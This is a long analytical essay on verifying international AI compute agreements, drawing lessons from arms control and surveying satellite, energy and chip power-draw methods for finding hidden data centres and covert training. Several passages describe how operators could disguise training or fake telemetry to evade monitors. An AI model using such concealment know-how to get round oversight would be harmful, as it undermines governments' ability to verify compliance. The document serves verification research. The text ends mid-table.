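Biological weapons show that verification can fail badly even when the forbidden activity is physical, if it looks like ordinary medicine. Scientists may study the same microbe to cure a disease, defend soldiers against it or spread it, and they use much of the same equipment for all three. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. According to Vaynman and Volpe, most weapons programmes were small, and states hid them within larger defensive research projects. Observers watching a building from a distance could not tell which work was going on inside.

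More intrusive inspections might have helped, but they can reveal too much when a technology is what Vaynman and Volpe call highly integrated, meaning that armed forces or civilian industries use it for many purposes. An inspector looking for one forbidden use will then see many other things. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish but not very integrated, because a uranium enrichment plant has few connections with the rest of the economy. An inspector there learns little beyond nuclear work, and many states have accepted such visits. Biotechnology is both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated into civilian industry. After scientists learned to modify genes in the 1970s, companies found more and more uses for the technique, and by 2000 US regulators had approved over 125 genetically engineered drugs. Inspectors visiting a laboratory could have learned very valuable commercial secrets.

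The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but included no system for checking compliance. The United States had decided to end its programme because it saw little military use for such weapons, and it thought the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union disagreed and built up a large programme, which other governments found difficult to detect. Negotiations to add verification to the treaty collapsed in the early 2000s.

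Chemical weapons complicate this explanation. Vaynman and Volpe score chemical technology the same as modern biotechnology, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, little integration into armed forces and high integration into civilian industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system. They point out that the chemical industry was older, had fewer secrets to lose and was already used to government inspectors, while biotechnology companies fought hard against inspections. This is plausible, but it means that distinguishability and integration do not predict the outcome by themselves.

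Part of the remaining difference may be that some weapons are distinctive up close. A factory making a nerve agent can look like any other chemical plant from outside, and sarin is a clear, odourless liquid, like many ordinary chemicals. But a laboratory can identify sarin from a sample, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that it has no civilian use. Finding a dangerous microbe proves much less, because researchers may have it for a good reason. Chips in an AI data centre are more like the microbe, since the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

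Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect international controls on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike, and that armies and companies will both use AI for so many things that neither will let inspectors examine it. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but concede that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast is most convincing for a ban on military uses. Inspectors enforcing a limit on the amount of computation wouldn't need to distinguish military from civilian uses, but they would still be inside buildings that hold other people's secrets.

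### The bomb programme Iraq hid

The IAEA failed to notice secret nuclear facilities in Iraq, among other states. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to acquiring a nuclear weapon while hiding the extent and progress of its programme from the United States. For years afterwards, it continued to hide parts of the programme and most of its biological weapons work. Coe and Vaynman report that these were discovered only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

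Iraq never set off a nuclear explosion, so seismometers had nothing to record. It was preparing to make a bomb, and that work can be done inside ordinary-looking buildings without shaking the ground in other countries.

Poor detection later led to the opposite mistake. In 2002 US intelligence concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Analysts had hardly any direct evidence, but this did not surprise them because Iraq had been so good at concealment.

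Finding no violation is weak evidence that none exists when monitoring would probably miss one. If a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that another state has a secret programme, and its monitoring would detect one nine times out of ten, then finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If its monitoring would detect one only once in ten times, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 47 per cent. Governments can therefore be reassured when a test-ban network that would probably have recorded a large explosion records nothing, but a lack of reports from spies in Iraq could not give them the same reassurance.

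### When inspection reveals too much

More inspectors might have prevented the Iraq War, but Saddam Hussein had a reason to keep them out even after he had nothing to hide. The inspectors needed to visit his palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes. But he lived in those palaces, and that service protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, so inspections that could have proved his compliance might also have made him easier to kill.

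Coe and Vaynman regard this conflict between transparency and security as the main obstacle to arms control. They analyse it with a mathematical model in which one state may secretly build a weapon and another tries to detect this. Call the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period λ, and the chance that the other state detects an effort under way τ. Cheating costs k, the finished weapon would bring a gain G, and S is the benefit of the agreement that a cheater would lose. Leaving out the model's discount for future periods, the state has no reason to cheat if

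(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain, minus the cost. The state loses the agreement if it finishes the weapon, because the others will then know, or if it has not finished but the monitors notice.

Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the agreement holds as long as the monitors have at least a one in three chance of detecting the effort. Doubling the chance of success to 20 per cent raises the required chance of detection to 87.5 per cent, so monitoring that is good enough for a slow weapons programme may be inadequate for a fast one.

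The inspected state can also accept only so much monitoring. Suppose it could safely allow inspections with a 50 per cent chance of detection, but any closer look would reveal too much about its defences. It could then agree to a ban on the slower programme but not on the faster one. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some imperfect level of monitoring would always be enough for a deal. In their model, fear of cheating prevents an agreement only when the monitoring needed to address it would also endanger the inspected state.

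Governments have worried about this even when they had nothing illegal to conceal. In the 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces because inspectors would have seen how little it had in its stores. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The INF treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, allowed inspections at fewer places. At one factory, the Americans could use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

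Seismic monitoring has less of this problem because a distant station records ground motion, which reveals little about the bomb beyond its approximate size. Digital locks can also enforce a rule without revealing what the owner is doing, which gives restriction an advantage over detection as long as the lock works.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

AI may help inspectors learn more from less access, which Daley argues could make agreements harder to reach. He considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare all AI training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them. A single report that a data centre stayed below the limit reveals little, but a long series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combining the reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements could reveal much more. The inspected country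 also has to consider what future AI systems might learn from data that the other side has kept.

Daley says a technically stronger monitor could "narrow the space for agreement". The inspected country, worried about spying, might offer less data, which would leave the other side less sure that it was complying. Politicians who distrusted the agreement would then demand more access, and the inspected country would become even more worried about spying.

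The argument is sound as a warning, but better analysis can also make an agreement easier. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, it lets the verifier reach the necessary chance of detection with less access. But any given amount of access also reveals more secrets, so the inspected country will tolerate less of it. An agreement becomes harder only if this second effect is larger. At the missile factory, a carefully designed sensor made agreement easier because it revealed the answer to one question and kept the rest hidden.

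Daley's own remedy resembles that sensor. He wants the inspected country to be able to check what the monitors collect, keep and pass on, rather than trust their promises. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley only conjectures that this would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Even a perfect system would not stop intelligence agencies from combining its results with what they learned elsewhere.

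### The three cases compared

The table shows how underground nuclear tests, the Clipper chip and copy protection score on the six properties. "Yes" means the property helps the party enforcing the rule. The scores are judgements, and the same case can score differently depending on its scale. For example, a large nuclear test is much easier to distinguish from an earthquake than a very small test is.

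Three cases cannot show how much each property matters, especially since nuclear testing does well on nearly all of them. Comparisons where little changed except one property are better evidence. For example, Soviet missiles became easier to limit once they no longer looked like space rockets, and the Soviet Union could hide a missile's telemetry much more easily than its silo. The Clipper chip most likely failed because people could use other encryption instead, while copy protection most likely failed because users held the protected material themselves and, once one of them broke the protection, the results could spread to others.

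| Property that helps enforcement | Underground nuclear tests | Clipper chip | Copy protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person acting cannot suppress the trace | Yes, except for very small or decoupled tests | Partly: a wiretap shows that a call is scrambled, but only if police are already listening | No for copying at home; partly for sharing with strangers |
| The trace is distinctive | Mostly: small tests can resemble earthquakes | No: innocent and criminal calls look alike | Partly: a film offered online is recognisable, private copying is not |
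| The enforcing party controls the device | Yes: stations abroad are out of the tester's reach | No: users had the chip, though agencies held the spare keys | No, except for servers run by the company |
| One failure does not spread | Mostly: each new test risks detection again | Partly: others could reuse a workaround, but it took some skill | No: one copy can supply everyone |
| There is no unrestricted substitute | Yes for an explosion, though a state may do without testing | No: ordinary computers offered strong encryption | No, once somebody releases an unprotected copy |
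| The rule can tolerate small violations | Partly: governments disagree about the value of very small tests | No: the people who avoid it may be its main targets | Yes, if enough customers still pay |

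## Can a hidden AI data centre be found by its energy use?

Analysts can probably find an AI data centre that draws 10 megawatts (MW) or more if its owner has not tried to hide it. A site a tenth of that size is much harder to pick out because it has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or a hospital. With 10 MW, a developer can do a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Some proposed treaties set much lower limits, and the power needed to train a model of a given ability is falling.

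### Why computing produces heat

A chip calculates by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a little electric charge through material that resists it, which turns electricity into heat. A chip has no moving parts to drive, so practically all the power it draws ends up as heat. If the operator doesn't remove the heat, the chip slows down or shuts off.

A data centre also needs power for memory, ordinary processors, and the pumps and fans that cool the equipment. *AI Chip Owners*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its AI chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so a kilowatt per chip is, if anything, a little low for a whole site.

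### What shows on the outside

A data centre has to expel its heat, and the equipment that does this is usually visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators along the building, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

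Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity. When Epoch AI had only other estimates to compare with, its own were between 77 and 118 per cent of them. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1,500 MW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

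A data centre, unlike an explosion, takes a long time to build and then stays where it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. Satellite images show the construction clearly. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site at Ajman were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were still unfinished.

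Infrared images can help show whether a finished site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. SatVu, which launched a new infrared satellite in March 2026, offers images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company also wants to use them to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns, which run day and night too.

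Some data centres burn gas to generate their own electricity, and the exhaust could also reveal them. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used a NASA satellite instrument to study the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with roughly 770,000 AI chips and a demand of nearly 1,000 MW. They averaged the measurements over two-week periods and first detected a plume in December 2025. After February 2026 the plant emitted about 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, around 19 times what they expected from its permit. Their method would not have detected the plume at the expected rate of 47 kg an hour.

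This method could therefore have missed the largest operating data centre in the United States if its power plant had met the permit's standards. A plant can reduce by-products such as nitrogen oxides while generating the same electricity, much as a missile can fly without readable telemetry. Heat from the chips is a more reliable trace because no filter can remove it.

### The 10-megawatt limit

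Koopmanschap and Barten examine how a site's outside signs change with its size, which they measure in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual.

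At 1,000 equivalents, or 1 MW, the site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 equivalents, it fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioning on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Smaller data centres are also much more common. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW.

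They conclude that unconcealed sites of 10,000 equivalents are "still mostly detectable", and that detection becomes much harder below this size. They cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

### How much evidence supports the limit?

The 10 MW figure comes largely from one test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

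Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A program that recognised half of all small sites would miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could begin to fail nearer 4 MW than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

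The results above 10 MW may be too encouraging for a different reason. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many real data centres the program recognised, but not how many other buildings it mistook for data centres. If it made that mistake with one building in 1,000, a search of a million would produce 1,000 false alarms for analysts to investigate.

The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious. It mainly studied sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and even for these it considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction at a known location than for finding data centres "from scratch". It describes automated detection as still "primarily conceptual".

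Amazon's data centres partly support both views. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. A search for cooling towers would therefore miss some large sites that nobody was trying to hide. But when a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers soon found them, because they knew which county to search and what Amazon's buildings looked like.

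Koopmanschap and Barten also use Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which they say covers 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, describes this figure as a share of the computing capacity delivered by November 2025, so it does not convert exactly into a number of chips. A year later Epoch AI put its coverage at 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent.

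Neither percentage is the probability of finding a hidden site. Epoch AI concentrates on large data centres, mostly in the United States, and often starts from news reports and company announcements. Many sites are probably missing because Epoch AI has not added them, not because they are hidden. A government searching for a secret site could not start from a company announcement, but it would have spies and better satellites.

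Sales records account for more of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

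That limit is very high. A million H100s could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours, although they would need as much power as Colossus 2 and would be hard to hide in one place. The estimate may also miss some chips, since Epoch AI leaves smuggled ones out of its figures for China. A record of who bought a chip also does not show where it is now, a problem that chip registries are meant to solve.

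### From a compute threshold to a power supply

To find out whether outside detection could help enforce a compute threshold, a verifier has to convert FLOP into megawatts. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s took 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each. If each chip accounts for a kilowatt of the site's power, the site draws 10 MW. A kilowatt is 1,000 joules a second, so each FLOP takes

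1,000 ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁻¹² joules.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 6.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a tenth of the energy, so 1,000 chips drawing a total of 1 MW can complete it in the same 29 days.

A developer who spreads a training run over a longer time uses the same energy but draws less power, which makes the run harder to detect because outside observers look for signs of power draw.

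Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in four proposals from 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit it above 10²⁴ and require monitoring above 10²². *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would each require a licence above 10²⁵ and prohibit training above 10²⁷. The table converts these thresholds into power, using the same assumptions about the chips.

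| Threshold | Proposed rule | Power for a 29-day run | Power for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibition in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 MW | 79 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibition in *Toward a Global Regime*; licence in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10 MW | 0.8 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition in *An International Agreement* | 1 MW | 0.08 MW |
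| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring in *An International Agreement* | 0.01 MW | Less than 0.001 MW |

Only a run at the highest threshold would draw well over the 10 MW limit whether it was quick or slow. At 10²⁵ FLOP, analysts might notice a quick run but would probably miss one spread over a year. A run of 10²² FLOP could take place in an ordinary office. *An International Agreement* proposes supplementing outside detection by moving chips into monitored facilities and tracking new chips.

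A limit on processing speed is easier to check from outside than a limit on total computation, because a developer cannot avoid it by running a smaller site for longer. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit those above 10²⁰. If each H100 counts as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, these limits correspond to 10 MW and 100 MW. Still, a site just under the lower limit could complete about 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

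These figures depend on how efficiently the chips work. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If a developer still achieves 40 per cent of the maximum, every power figure in the table halves. A 29-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP then needs only 5 MW, which is between the power levels of the data centres that Clymer's program missed and those it recognised.

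### A load that other buildings share

A developer needs a lot of electricity to train a large model, but many other businesses use just as much. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night, so a utility could search its records for large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search would also find smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. Among smaller loads, it would find cold stores and telephone exchanges.

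Cryptocurrency mines are especially similar to AI data centres, since they are also buildings full of chips that run all day. The US government has identified 137 in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The largest, at up to 500 MW, can use as much electricity in 14 hours as the entire 10²⁵ FLOP run (6.9 GWh). Utility records are also available only if the utility cooperates, and they do not cover electricity that a site generates for itself.

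A building known to be a data centre may have nothing to do with AI, and Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show the difference. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a statistical model trained on public information about sites with known AI equipment. The model could identify groups of data centres where evidence of AI was more common than average, but it could not firmly classify individual sites. Finding out whether AI chips are training a model or only running one requires measurements much closer to the chips.

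Governments could reduce this problem with a broad rule like the ban on all nuclear explosions. An AI treaty could require states to declare every data centre above 10 MW, whatever it does. An undeclared centre would then be a violation in itself. Inspectors could visit every declared site if Pilz and Heim's estimate is roughly right, although they warned that it was probably too low. A limit of 0.1 MW would cover tens of thousands of sites, and many owners would have to report harmless computer rooms.

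### Why the signal is shrinking

The energy needed to train an AI model of a given ability falls as developers improve their methods, whereas a nuclear explosion of a given yield releases as much energy today as it did in 1960. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that governments would have to keep lowering a compute threshold for it to cover the same abilities, but they do not estimate how fast. If the computation needed halved every year, then a little over three years from now, training a model that takes 10 MW today would take about 1 MW.

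Chips are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site there has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 MW for its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts per equivalent. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 equivalents and use 395 MW, or about 0.44 kilowatts each, so the same computation would need little more than a third of the power. Some sites are already more efficient than Omaha. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* gives 16 MW for 20,000 equivalents, or 0.8 kilowatts each.

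A developer can also divide a training run among several sites. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before combining results, which makes it practical to put the groups far apart. The total energy stays the same, but each site needs less power.

It is unclear how well decentralised training works for the largest models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) refers to its "growing success" and describes it as a problem for inspectors looking for undeclared clusters. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. But they call this a pessimistic assumption, chosen so that their proposals would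 still work in difficult conditions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the trend but do not measure it.

Training a model across several sites has already proved practical at some scales. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, using its own fast network. In 2024 Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet on machines on three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10²⁵, so it is little evidence of whether a state could do the same with a much larger model.

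Dividing a run also gives the verifier more sites to find. Suppose analysts have a 90 per cent chance of finding one 10 MW site. If the developer uses ten 1 MW sites instead, and analysts have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each, the probability that they find at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

or 65 per cent. If the chance for each site is only 1 per cent, the result falls to about 10 per cent. Dividing the run therefore helps the developer most when small sites are almost impossible to find. More sites may also mean more employees who could report them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work when a developer uses many small clusters.

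Suppose these changes happen together: chips improve as much as Epoch AI projects for Omaha, better methods halve the computation needed, and the developer uses ten sites. A training run that now takes 10 MW at one site would take about 0.2 MW at each of the ten, far below the size that analysts can reliably find. A run that now takes 1,000 MW, about the power of Colossus 2, would still take more than 18 MW at each site. Outside detection is therefore more likely to expose a secret attempt to match today's largest training runs than an attempt to match runs a hundred times smaller.

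## Can power draw show what AI chips are computing?

Once a verifier knows where a data centre is, a sensor on its power supply can help show what the chips inside are doing. On a single chip, researchers have used the supply current to tell training from inference with about 97 per cent accuracy. For whole data centres, the evidence so far comes from simulation. Power draw also reveals the kind of work much better than the amount, which is what a compute threshold limits.

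### The rhythm of training

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run examples through the model. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, they work out how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to its errors. An update then changes those numbers slightly. When many chips train one model, they exchange results during each step, and all must wait for the slowest.

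These phases draw different amounts of power. Arithmetic takes a lot, so the draw is high during the two passes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which the draw falls by about 30 per cent while the chips exchange results, and a full cycle takes roughly a second. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it causes a short dip in power even on a single chip.

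Chips that answer chatbot users have no common rhythm of this kind. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds new ones and removes finished ones at every step. Reading a prompt also takes more arithmetic than writing the answer. The power draw therefore varies irregularly, though these chips may use as much energy as chips that work in sync.

### Whose instrument is it?

Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second from nine types of chip during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Their program recognised training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads.

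These results assume that the readings are genuine. The operator's own software collects them, so a dishonest operator could invent readings or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say that if the operator owns the chips, their method needs hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

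A verifier can instead attach its own sensor to the power cable. It then controls the instrument, as it would a seismometer outside the inspected country, but the sensor has to be inside the inspected party's building.

### One chip, 930 recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp tested such a sensor in September 2026. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The probe measures current through the magnetic field around the cables, without touching the electronics. It took ten million readings a second in five-second recordings.

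They used 17 openly available language models. For each model, they recorded inference and three kinds of training ten times each, for 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle, for a total of 930.

A program learned to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. On language models it had not learned from, it was right 97 per cent of the time, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. The dip during the update was the most useful sign of training. The expensive sampling rate mattered little, since accuracy was still about 95 per cent with only one reading in 256.

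Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. A real cheater might use a disguise that the verifier has never seen, so they trained the detector on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, and the other between 48 and 88 per cent. An extra rule that checks for the update's dip raised that to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers designed the rule for this particular disguise, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the detector would do against a new one.

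The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which the researchers measured the slowdown, so a run that normally takes 29 days would take between 40 and 95.

The experiment was limited to a single chip, and its recordings of inference covered only the reading of prompts. A chatbot also writes answers, which loads the chip differently.

### From a chip to a building

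A site with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 of these probes. Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Such detailed recordings may also reveal trade secrets, since other researchers have worked out a model's design from a chip's electrical emissions.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore studied a single meter on the supply of a rack or a whole building. Their October 2026 study used only simulated power draw. The training part of the simulation uses figures from published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings.

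In the simulated building, one large job takes 90 per cent of the AI power while eight small training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data.) The detector has to classify the large job as training or inference. It uses a technique from sonar to track the one-second beat as the beat speeds up and slows down. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings where the large job was inference.

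A fairly basic meter is enough, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second blends the high and low parts of the cycle, which cuts the detection rate to 32 per cent. The half-hourly totals that utilities often use for billing would not show the cycle at all.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of hiding the beat, and the detector still caught most of them nearly every time. The most effective method escaped detection in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector caught 87 per cent of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,000.

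This concealment did not slow the chips down, but it made the model learn less from the same amount of computation. In tests with a very small language model, the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same quality, or 267 per cent more with a related method that was worse at concealment. A 93 per cent increase would lengthen a 29-day run to 56 days. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a large model.

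A series of secret nuclear tests is easier to catch than a single one, but watching a training run for longer does not always make it easier to detect. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs that used the most effective method, the signs of training were too weak for this test to find, however long it continued.

The beat is also less reliable evidence than the heat from the chips, because it depends on how engineers organise the work. Some data centres may install equipment that smooths their demand to protect the electricity grid, which could also flatten the beat even if the operator has nothing to hide. The verifier would then have to put its meter between that equipment and the chips. Some harmless work has a similar beat, including large batches of inference that repeat the same operations.

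### Checking what the operator declared

A verifier may only need to detect that a chip is doing undeclared work, not whether that work is training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested whether a chip's current matched the work its operator had declared. Inspectors would first record the current while a chip did each kind of declared work. A program would then raise an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. The purpose of the undeclared work would not matter, just as the purpose of an explosion does not matter under a ban on all nuclear explosions.

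Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 chip running a small language model. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and idling. A detection program with no examples of training to learn from flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, the shortest lasting about five seconds.

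The program raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, though that is too short a test to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Across 10,000 chips, that rate would produce about 60,000 alarms an hour.

The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip later sat idle. Inspectors would quickly notice this mistake. A less obvious mistake was to use idling to set the alarm level but leave it out of the examples of declared work. The program then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so inspectors would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Corrupt recordings could cause the same failure.

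Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and later run some training themselves to check that the alarm works. These checks would still not reveal every fault, because the program might detect ordinary training but miss training that looks more like the declared work.

The November recordings also provided an independent test of two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One classified all the prompt reading as training. The other did so only 2.4 per cent of the time, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Both experiments used the same type of chip, though with different models and measurement settings. A detector that is 97 per cent accurate in one laboratory may therefore do much worse in another, and especially in a commercial data centre.

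### How much work did the chip do?

Every operation takes energy, so the electricity bill might seem a good way to check whether an operator has kept to a compute threshold. The relation is

energy = (number of operations × energy per operation) + overhead,

where the overhead covers cooling, idling and so on. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on the A100, the predecessor of the H100, and found a range from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of this variation came from the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. With 16-bit numbers alone, the range was still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others.

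Suppose an operator declares 10¹⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers. They could honestly take anything from 1,100 to 2,190 joules, so a verifier has to accept a reading of 2,190. But if they took only 1,100, there are 1,090 joules left over. At 0.76 picojoules each, the lowest estimate for additional 16-bit operations, this could have paid for

1,090 ÷ (0.76 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden operations,

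which is more than the operator declared. The chip also needs enough free time to do them.

Given this time limit and the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a verifier who knows only the power draw and the declared number format cannot rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a format that the chip processes faster. It is a conservative upper limit and includes operations on zeros, which do nothing useful. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the machine's capacity.

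More information reduces the upper limit to 0.059, but only if the verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips, knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and makes assumptions about both the hidden work and the overhead. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use.

The researchers give no limit for a whole data centre. If the 0.059 limit applied to 10,000 H100s, which could perform at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, the verifier could not rule out about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden computation. That exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold of the strictest proposed training ban.

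### False alarms among 100,000 chips

Most chips covered by a treaty would be doing permitted work, so even an accurate detector could produce mainly false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's program recognised 98.9 per cent of training and raised false alarms on 3.06 per cent of other work. About 97 per cent of its alarms were correct, but 62 per cent of the runs in their collection were training.

Suppose that inspectors check 100,000 chips once each, that 100 of them are secretly training, and that the program does as well as it did in the study. The inspectors can expect

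100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 correct alarms

and

99,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,057 false alarms.

Only about 3 per cent of the alarms would be correct. The table shows how that share changes if more of the chips are secretly used for training.

| Chips secretly training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
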